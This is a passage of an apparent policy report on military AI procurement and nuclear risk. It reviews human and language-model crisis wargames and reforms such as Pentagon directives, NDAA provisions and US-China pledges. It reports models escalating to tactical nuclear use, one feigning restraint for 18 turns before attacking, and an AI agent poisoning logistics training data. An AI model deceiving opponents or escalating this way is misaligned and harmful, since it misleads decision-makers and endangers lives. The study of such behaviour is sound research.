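Some analysts think the sceptics focus too narrowly on second-strike forces. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) argues that any technology that greatly changes the balance of power is a concern, even if it leaves those forces untouched. A state that gains a large advantage in conventional war might be tempted to use it, as the stability-instability paradox suggests.

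The sceptics have the most trouble explaining how the best-protected countries behave. The United States and Russia have had missile submarines for decades and could wait out a doubtful warning, yet both keep land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. Those missiles sit in fixed silos that an attack could destroy, which puts pressure on a president to decide before the first explosion. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that if the United States gave them up and relied on submarines and aircraft, it could wait until it had confirmed that nuclear weapons had hit. While those missiles remain in service, an error in warning software could still reach a leader who has only minutes to judge it.

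## What do crisis games show once both sides have AI?

Real crises offer almost no evidence of whether a president with minutes to judge a warning would trust the software, overrule it or wait for a second source. The nearest case may be the brief war between India and Pakistan in 2025. According to Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, it was probably the first conflict between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used AI-augmented weapons. Researchers can't rerun that war without the AI to see what difference it made, so they use crisis games, in which participants manage a confrontation with forces they already have.

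Crisis games can show whether users would switch a system on, how far they would trust it and how they might react to a rival's, all of which a ministry would want to know before buying. Because the games start after the system has been bought, they don't test whether the purchase was wise. In several recent games, language models have played instead of people, so the results show how those models behave rather than how people would.

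### Autonomy as a signal of resolve

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, describes an early example, a wargame about a conventional conflict in which the forces included AI and autonomous systems. To show resolve, players changed how autonomous their systems were. The speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation.

The players used autonomy much as a Cold War leader might have used a higher alert level. In a crisis, commanders may turn up a system's autonomy because it looks dangerous, even though the ministry that bought the adjustable setting probably expected operators to choose the safest level for each task. Outside a game, a rival might never see the change, and the state would then have taken on the danger without deterring the rival.

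The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. RAND calls the work exploratory. One game can show that fast machines can lead players to escalate under a particular set of rules, but not how often that would happen.

### CSIS's randomised games

Jensen, Atalan and Macias objected in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* that researchers had tested such warnings only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. In early 2023 they ran two games designed as a randomised trial. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. Green and Purple both had a second-strike capability.

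The organisers split the players at random. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the organisers had scripted so that the crisis got worse whatever the players did:

1. In a crisis short of war, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
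2. Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's network that it should hit.
3. Purple attacked Green itself with conventional weapons, striking its early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened to go nuclear.

One of CSIS's two main findings is that knowledge of the rival's AI had no observable effect on overall strategy. Most players in both groups combined several kinds of response and looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders. The two groups' estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly either.

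The second finding is that AI would change how states fight below the nuclear threshold, because they would choose which parts of each other's networks to attack. Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed confusing the systems that supported its decisions, to slow the crisis down, while those who did not know preferred to hit its weapons. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its models working from old data and giving worse advice. This finding rests mainly on what players said, since the difference in their choice of targets was not statistically significant.

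Only one difference between the groups was statistically significant. In the third round, players who did not know how Purple used AI chose a stronger conventional response, arguing that a hard blow might end the war sooner. If that result holds up, keeping a new system's capabilities secret may lead a rival to hit harder. But CSIS made about six comparisons between the groups. Even if knowledge of AI had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time.

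The finding of no effect is just as fragile. With 14 or 15 players in a group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting only a very large change, such as a rise from 25 to 75 per cent in the share of players choosing a response. There was a hint of a smaller effect in the first round. Sixty per cent of the uninformed group's choices were moderately severe, compared with 36 per cent in the informed group, which chose more of the mildest options. CSIS interprets the uninformed group's choices as probing by players trying to find out what Purple could do.

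Neither group faced a rival without AI, so the trial could not measure how AI itself affects a crisis. CSIS recommends adding a group that faces such a rival, along with more players from outside the United States.

### A weapon that had passed its tests

The Hoover Institution at Stanford ran a crisis game in which the players had an AI system of their own. *AI GONE AWRY Game*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, reports that the sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024. The game was set in 2026, during a standoff near Taiwan in which small Chinese militia vessels crowded an American carrier group. Teams of players acted as deputy cabinet officials and advised the president on whether to switch on the AI system, which linked the defences of all the ships.

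The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), a player briefing, described an AI system that a defence ministry might well have bought. The system had met every test requirement but had never been used in a crisis. It could let a person decide whether to fire, or act alone and be 25 to 30 per cent more effective.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, analysed the choices of 214 players in 48 teams. They randomly varied whether teams read that the AI system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of the time in tests, and whether its crew had basic or thorough training. In the second half of the game, the president turned on the system regardless of the team's advice, and a destroyer killed several Chinese fishermen. China then either moved to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan or called for calm.

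China's behaviour changed what the teams did. The system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect.

That result is discouraging for anyone trying to raise a system's accuracy from 80 to 97 per cent. Senior officials may not know how to use a test score, or they may have worked out how many mistakes even an accurate system would make. The script mentions hundreds of incidents over three days. With 300 incidents, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time still makes about three mistakes, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time makes about 90. If a single mistake could start a war with China, a cautious team might refuse to give either system full control. The published result fits either explanation, but the first calls for training the officials and the second for a much stricter accuracy requirement.

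The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, the game could detect only a large change, such as from roughly 30 to 70 per cent of teams. The West Point cadets, whose task of identifying aircraft was much simpler, did rely more on an adviser they believed was well tested.

Keating, a journalist, played a version of the game on the Chinese side in autumn 2025. Keating's team learned that its system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group that day kept a person in charge of firing, however bad the crisis became. The system then malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway, because the accident was part of the script. The game shows how people behave after such an accident, but it can't show how likely one is or whether human control would prevent it.

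### Advice that players did not trust

While the Hoover teams judged a weapon, players in an earlier exercise sponsored by the US State Department judged AI that feeds into nuclear decisions. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, brought together AI researchers and policy specialists to advise the leader of an invented country. The AI moved deeper into the nuclear command network (NC3) as the rounds went on. Players first decided whether to adopt it, then saw a rival try to match them. Later, the AI merged their data, advised on decisions, came under attack and helped with targeting.

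Players trusted human sources of advice more than machine sources. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure how much more, but suggest that someone do so. Some players said officials already know roughly how much to doubt a human report but have no such feel for an algorithm's output. Others replied that people overestimate how accurate human intelligence is. If these other players are right, distrusting the machine could make decisions worse.

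The players found a tool for reducing casualties fairly unproblematic, but a tool that estimated the risk of escalation was far more controversial. Although they were wary of many of the systems, they were willing to leave them running during the crisis to collect better data on their accuracy. Some would test a system in a crisis but not use it. Testing may be hard to keep separate from use, because an official who can see the machine's estimate during a test has already received its advice.

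Players also feared that rivals would skip testing in a rush to catch up, the same fear that drives both buyers in the two-state game. Yet some players wanted to move money from AI research into conventional forces and missiles, so worry about a rival's AI did not always make players want more AI of their own.

The mix of participants affected the game. The AI researchers asked whether the systems in the scenario were realistic, while the policy specialists could not tell and distrusted what they found hard to understand. Wehsener and colleagues think a group of decision-makers with little technical background would have produced very different results, and such a group is arguably closer to a real cabinet.

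Many players worried that an enemy might have corrupted their data. A Taiwan exercise in CSIS's *Red Kraken* suggests that this worry should extend to routine purchases too. An AI agent playing the attacker found that the American side had left its AI-enabled logistics software undefended. It targeted the training data and the approval process, corrupting the information that planners used to schedule cargo. A ministry would miss the risk of such sabotage if it judged logistics software only by the harm an accidental error could do.

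The Institute for Security and Technology returned to the subject on 10 April 2025 with a workshop in Washington for more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. As Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* sets out, they discussed four imagined worlds:

- AI runs deep in nuclear command, under agreed international rules.
- AI runs just as deep, with no rules.
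- States deliberately keep AI out of everything but support work.
- The United States and China are cautious, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea are not.

The designers decided in advance that the first world would be stable and the second volatile, so the workshop could not test whether rules produce stability. It is useful because it makes officials list what would have to happen for each world to come about. In the first world, governments agree on rules only after AI errors have brought them close to nuclear war over Ukraine and Taiwan.

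### Payne's nuclear tournament

Crisis games cost little to run with language models as players, and since 2024 researchers have had the models play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes one of the first such studies. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons.

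Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the others six times and a copy of themselves once, which made 21 games. In every turn a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgment.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it would do and then secretly chose what it actually did.

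Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which were described to them only in words. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The share varied a good deal from model to model.

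| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

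Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the table's last column began as accidents, when the program pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. A critic on GreaterWrong objects in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that the accidents could only make a move more aggressive. That is a fair objection to counting those two wars against GPT-5.2, but it matters much less for the tactical-use figures, which are far too high for an occasional accident to explain.

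The most relevant result for a buyer is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often in games with a deadline. It used them once in six games (17 per cent) without a deadline, and in all eight games with a set final turn. In one of those eight, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then launched a large nuclear attack, which it described as limited to military targets. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure was the cause. Even so, a ministry that had tested this model as a planning assistant only in open-ended crises would have judged it cautious. The missile-recognition program, which worked until the viewing angle changed, posed the same testing problem.

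### Is it the model or the game?

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that the models' escalation is unsurprising because they learn from what people have written about nuclear strategy, most of which concerns threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They keep their doubts for private meetings, which are missing from the models' training data.

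This is plausible, but it predicts that models will escalate in almost any nuclear crisis. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that they don't. Their two AI players led nuclear-armed neighbours with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

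League and Dawson suspect that the goal caused the escalation, but they are cautious because they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and a list full of nuclear options may prompt players to use one. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying the goal and the format separately.

The evidence so far suggests that behavior depends on both the model and the game. GPT-5.2 behaved differently with a deadline than without one, and its training was the same in both cases, so training alone can't explain the change. But models also differ from one another when they face the same questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, in many versions and five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the 76 scenarios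 about escalation, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly.

These models seem much less prone to nuclear escalation than Payne's. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers, depending on the model. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random answers would have been nuclear 40 per cent of the time. The model that chose actual nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

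Much of the contrast disappears when the results are counted in the same unit. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. With an 8 per cent chance per decision of a nuclear threat or nuclear use, 92 per cent of games would include at least one. Decisions in a real game aren't independent, because one side's threat provokes the other, and that could push the totals higher. A staff that consults a model many times during a crisis should consider the total risk rather than the rate for a single answer.

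The benchmark asked each question separately, with no opponent responding, so it does not replicate Payne's tournament. All five runs produced the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so a single run proves little. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea, and for three models, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival made nuclear answers more common.

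### Why model players can't stand in for leaders

Panda and Reddie mainly object to what people conclude from such games. They see wargames as a way to study human judgment under pressure, with players who bring their careers, habits and fears, and can explain afterwards why they held back. Payne largely agrees that a game between models produces data about models, and calls the subject machine psychology, so the criticism applies more to the headlines than to the paper.

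The Hoover game gives the clearest evidence that models are poor substitutes for human players, because Lamparth and colleagues also had three models play it. On a coarse comparison, the models behaved much like the experts. But the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose only ten and nine of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 16 for GPT-3.5. All three models chose more often than people to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI pick targets while a person fired.

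The models' imitation of people was worst in the discussions. Each model had to write a conversation between the members of a team, and the members hardly ever disagreed. Telling the model that they were all strict pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team decided, though it presumably would with real people. These are old models, and later ones may well play a character better, but even a good imitation of a pacifist wouldn't show what a particular minister would do.

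League and Dawson point out that running a thousand games with one model measures that model's bias very precisely but doesn't remove it. Models can also repeat memorized history instead of reasoning. In a set of Napoleonic wargames they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

League and Dawson still want models in wargames because they expect people and AI to make future decisions together, and a game without the AI would leave out part of the team. They have a point, but their argument calls for mixed teams, and neither Payne's tournament nor the benchmark included human players. A general who reads a model's recommendation may follow it, reject it because it came from a machine, or ask for a different one. The West Point experiment found the first two reactions in the same group of cadets. An aggressive model might therefore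 do less harm in a sceptical staff than a mildly biased model would in a trusting one, and a buyer can't learn from a model's escalation record which kind of staff will use it.

### Why the games disagree

| Game | Players | What the organisers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | People | No comparison reported | Machine speed led to unintended escalation |
| CSIS, 2023 | 29 experts | Whether players knew how the rival used AI | No visible effect on strategy, but a harder conventional response when they did not know |
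| Institute for Security and Technology, 2023 | AI and policy specialists | How deeply AI entered nuclear command | More trust in human sources than in machines |
| Hoover, 2023–24 | 214 people in 48 teams | Accuracy, crew training and China's behaviour | Only China's behaviour had a detectable effect |
| Payne, 2026 | Three language models | Opponent and scenario | Tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games |
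| League and Dawson, 2026 | Language models | Balance of weapons, then one side's goal | Nuclear use only after one side had a goal |

Some of the disagreements between the games come from their different scenarios. RAND's machines could act faster than the players, whereas in the CSIS games the AI stayed in the background and people made every decision, so the AI could not get out of control. The Hoover game had no nuclear options, while Payne's list included many. League and Dawson's players could stop fighting without failing at anything, until one of them had a goal.

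The choice of players also matters, but neither humans nor AI are consistently more aggressive. In December 2023, researchers at George Mason University adapted the Stanford game and compared a human team with an AI one. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the humans were more aggressive and the AI was mostly defensive. Lamparth and colleagues, whose game was originally the same, found that models could be more aggressive than people. The George Mason result comes from only one human team, which may explain part of the difference, and the prompt may explain the rest. When Lamparth and colleagues asked their models to decide directly, without writing out a discussion first, the models became less aggressive.

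The results depend partly on how the games are scored. The 95 per cent figure counts a game if either side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Counting each player separately in Payne's table gives 32 cases out of 42, or 76 per cent. For the Hoover game, Lamparth and colleagues classed every second-round action as aggressive except diplomacy and economic incentives, so even gathering more intelligence counted as aggressive. They acknowledge that the labels are subjective and use them only to compare one kind of player with another. The scores do not measure how warlike American officials are.

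Participants in both the nuclear exercise and the Hoover session that Keating joined were reluctant to let a machine make the final decision, and CSIS's players assumed that leaders would stay in charge. RAND's players, by contrast, increased autonomy to make a point. None of these people faced real missiles, so their caution may be harder to maintain aboard a ship under attack.

Players also paid more attention to the rival's actions than to the technical details of anyone's software. The Hoover teams responded to China's behaviour but not to a large difference in accuracy, and CSIS's players spent the first round trying to work out what Purple's leaders wanted. A ministry that buys a more reliable system may therefore have fewer accidents without its leaders changing how they plan to use it.

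Players in both the CSIS games and the nuclear exercise were uneasy when they did not know what a rival's AI could do, but only CSIS compared players who knew with players who did not, and its result is based on 29 people. The sources are also less independent than they look, because the same few researchers worked on or commented on several of them. Reddie helped design the nuclear exercise and later criticised how others interpreted Payne's tournament. Lamparth and Schneider worked on the Hoover game and on the 2024 study in which all five models escalated.

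## What could make buyers more careful?

In the Hoover Institution's crisis game, the accuracy of an AI system had no detectable effect on what the teams decided. If real leaders behave the same way, most of the caution has to come earlier, when a ministry decides what to buy. Some measures change the buyer's incentives, for instance by making officials answer for a bad purchase. Pledges and treaties are meant to reduce the fear of a rival, but a state that has signed one may suspect the rival of cheating. Such suspicion will be common because software is easy to hide, and a measure that fails once suspicion arises won't restrain anyone for long.

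### CSER's advice to the British Parliament

In evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee in 2020, CSER, the Cambridge centre that had helped to run the Ditchley workshops, warned that the Ministry of Defence might buy and field ML systems "prematurely". This was partly because private companies lead the research, most products are new, and developers rarely work to the standard of safety and security that defence needs. CSER also said that discussion of safe autonomous weapons had concentrated on the human operator, although risks can enter at every stage of a system's life.

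CSER asked the ministry to get better at assessing systemic risk, which includes failures that affect several systems at once. A programme manager has little reason to look for these, so somebody above the programmes has to check, for example, whether two warning systems were trained on the same simulated attacks. This check adds a review to a slow process, but the ministry could limit it to systems whose failure might affect nuclear forces or a network that many units share.

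CSER also wanted senior officials to answer for errors in procurement. In the earlier example, an official who would probably have left before the software failed counted only 5 of the state's expected loss of 20, less than the 10 in credit for fielding it early. If the ministry could also hold officials to account in half of the cases where they had moved on, the official would count 12.5, which is more than the credit, and would prefer to wait. Officials who fear blame may buy nothing, which can lead to deaths in a war. A ministry can reduce that danger by punishing people for skipping a check rather than for an unlucky result.

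In November 2024 Britain issued Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the ministry's directive on dependable AI. It applies throughout a system's life and provides for senior officers who answer for the responsible use of AI in each command. JSP 936 only partly meets CSER's recommendation, because this duty is looser than answering for an error in one purchase. The ministry can also change the directive without asking Parliament.

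Another recommendation was to keep procurement standards flexible in case international rules on autonomous weapons changed. That advice still holds, because UN talks may produce new rules by 2028, early in the life of a weapon ordered today. Suppliers dislike shifting requirements, but a contract can set a price for later changes.

The ministry has not followed CSER's advice to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons closer to those of Britain's allies. The ministry's definition in 2020 covered only machines that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which excluded almost everything being built. A House of Lords committee later found that Britain had no operational definition, and argued in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* that it could write one that would not quickly go out of date. A minister replied in April 2024 that states which ignore the law could use a definition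 to constrain the "legitimate research of responsible nations", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). That argument is about treaty talks, and a ministry still needs a definition for its own use, if only to decide which purchases require extra scrutiny.

Airforce Technology reports that the same committee said procurement for these weapons needed a "complete reset" and that the ministry must be able to assess bids with its own staff or hired experts. In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, UK ministers described the existing legal and safety rules as robust and said they were assessing how those rules might need to evolve.

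### What a contract can require

Goussac and Boulanin want ministries to build their promises about responsible AI into procurement. Ministries would turn words such as "reliable" and "traceable", which appear in most governments' principles, into published expectations about error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods. Each contract would then state what the supplier must prove, require the documents needed for a legal review, and call for a new assessment as the software changes.

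Contracts of this kind could change what sellers find profitable. Suppose one of the two companies with equally impressive tank-recognition software has spent an extra $3 million on removing faults, and its product has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in the first year, compared with 20 per cent for its competitor's. If the ministry holds back part of the price and keeps it after a failure, the careful company can expect a higher profit than its competitor once that part exceeds $20 million. The ministry doesn't need to see anyone's training data, because each company already knows its own risk of failure.

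However, a start-up may be unable to wait for $20 million, and the ministry loses competition if only the largest contractors can. It could hold back less, but it would then need the independent tests that Goussac and Boulanin also recommend, to catch problems the penalty doesn't deter. Published error rates might also help an enemy find weaknesses to exploit, so a ministry could publish the test method and keep the required figures secret.

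It is hard to tell how far anyone has adopted these ideas. An American plan for responsible military AI calls for standard contract terms on independent testing and performance monitoring, but Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to find out how states apply such commitments when they speed up a purchase.

SIPRI and Canada's defence department took the recommendations to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons in March 2026. At UN exchanges in Geneva that June, Irma Arguello discussed similar checks for states that import military AI and may come to depend on a foreign supplier. Her *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* lists five questions to ask before signing a contract. Importers have the least power to demand answers, which gives them a reason to agree on a shared set of questions.

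### Testing before and after fielding

Testing helps most when buyers underestimate the risk. In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee proposed stricter tests in its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon's independent testing office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". But the administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

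The draft would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose a system fails once in every 100 uses, and ten units each use it 30 times. Each unit has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and a unit that sees none may well report that the system is sound. The combined record has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. Engineers could also use it to check whether failures shared a cause, such as a recent update.

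A unit that expects punishment for a failure may not report it. Civil aviation gives some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, and an armed force could do the same. A secret record of these failures would still help engineers, and it would address the Pentagon's worry about exposing weaknesses to adversaries.

The House of Representatives passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after the Senate failed to open its debate. The House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through to operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published in mid-November, described the bill's future as still uncertain, with Democrats due to take over both chambers.

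### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to make failures less likely and less damaging. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, which brings in people whose careers depend less on the programme.

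The directive has gaps. Officials can waive some of these senior reviews (Human Rights Watch, 2023), and nobody has clearly defined "appropriate". The Pentagon has also said little about how it applies the rules to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The defence law for fiscal 2026 includes a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons and a framework for assessing AI models, according to LawAI.

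On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had told senators that it "absolutely needs updating" because of adversaries' capabilities and lessons from the war in Iran. He gave the example of a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, which leaves little time for a person to approve each shot. The department had asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

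In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego warns that a rapid revision could shorten testing and put American and allied troops at risk (Gallego 2026). His concern has some basis, since Trump's memorandum, as quoted by Gallego's office, directs the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But Trump also calls in the memorandum for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, according to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A yearly review could also tighten the rules as failures come to light. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

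The Senate committee's draft would put the existing review process into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The draft would also require ways for operators to stop a weapon, and records of how the weapon chose its targets.

### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

Congress set out a policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in the defence law for fiscal 2025. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or change how forces validate orders, and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must still require positive human action. The section is described in its title as a "sense of Congress", which usually means an opinion without legal force. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons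 in FY2025 NDAA* that it also leaves room for AI in early warning and strategic communications.

The Senate committee's 2026 draft is stricter and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. Paul Scharre's objection to AI that informs nuclear decisions applies to this draft too. Supporters can reply that a narrow ban is easier to pass, and that a person who has to act can at least doubt a warning, as Stanislav Petrov did.

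Pledges between states are meant to reduce the fear that a rival's machine might launch first. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words (BusinessLIVE, *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree*, 2024). It was the first time China had said so, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained that neither side was thought to be about to hand control to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). The pledge therefore required very little change from either government.

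Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, if US treasury secretary Scott Bessent's account is right. He told CNBC they had agreed that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement contains the agreement. Nobody has therefore settled what counts as "major". A state hit by a drone that picked its own target might consider the strike major even if the state that launched it did not.

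Neither country can check whether the other keeps its pledge, but a pledge can still be useful inside a government, since an officer who opposes an automated launch system can point to the president's words. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposed a more modest step before the leaders' May summit: the two sides would tell each other how they think AI could cause nuclear escalation. That would give each side some idea of which purchases alarm the other.

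### International principles and the UN talks

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which sets out non-binding principles on matters such as testing, training and human responsibility. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, and they were still holding workshops in February 2026, according to Goussac and Boulanin (2026). The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations, according to Ermert (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The summit's outcome document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), takes note of a commission's advice to build responsibility into systems from the design stage.

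Principles without penalties seem unlikely to stop a frightened government from buying a risky system, but they could have more influence on suppliers. A company might ignore testing requirements set by one small customer. If it sells to 35 countries with the same requirements, it has a reason to meet them once and advertise the result. For this to work, the signatories would have to write the principles into their contracts and keep to them even when a supplier offers quicker delivery without the tests.

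The UN has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, the convention's parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument in October. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

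The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which lets a single state block a treaty. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on the Guardian, Russia led the opposition and the United States also hesitated to accept binding rules, while China and Iran were open to a new protocol. Britain's government had already called a quick treaty "a gift to our adversaries" in the 2024 Lords debate.

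Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. But a treaty that the United States and Russia refused to join would do little to change how they choose weapons against each other. It might still influence them indirectly if their allies joined and refused to host or buy certain systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which overlap closely with what this report calls risky systems. States would have to agree on how much unpredictability is too much, a question procurement testers already struggle to answer.

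### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years in which their ships and aircraft had harassed one another and sometimes collided. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two navies met every year to review complaints, and neither had to give up any ships or weapons.

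Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It might help with the armed patrol boats described earlier, whose clash grew because neither country knew how strongly the other's boats would respond. An agreement could require uncrewed boats to stay 500 metres from foreign warships, broadcast a signal that marks them as uncrewed, and withdraw after a warning shot. Other ships could see whether a boat obeys these rules without inspecting its software, and neither country would have to reveal how strongly its boats are set to respond.

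This kind of agreement is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting arms. It gives buyers a reason to demand software that can comply with the rules and to test its compliance before delivery. It would not help with an intelligence program that mislabels a convoy, because other countries cannot observe the program in use.

A state might also deliberately send its boats too close and blame a software fault. The 1972 agreement had the same weakness, because a captain could claim a steering fault. Repeated "faults" would still damage the offender's credibility, and an agreement covering these boats could hold each state responsible for their behavior, whatever the cause. Both navies kept the 1972 agreement even after Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, during a dispute over rights of passage.

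The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks on AI by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, though the ministry gave few details. A channel works only if both sides answer it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined an American call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Rules of conduct agreed in advance would depend less on whether the other side answers.

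### Can anyone verify software?

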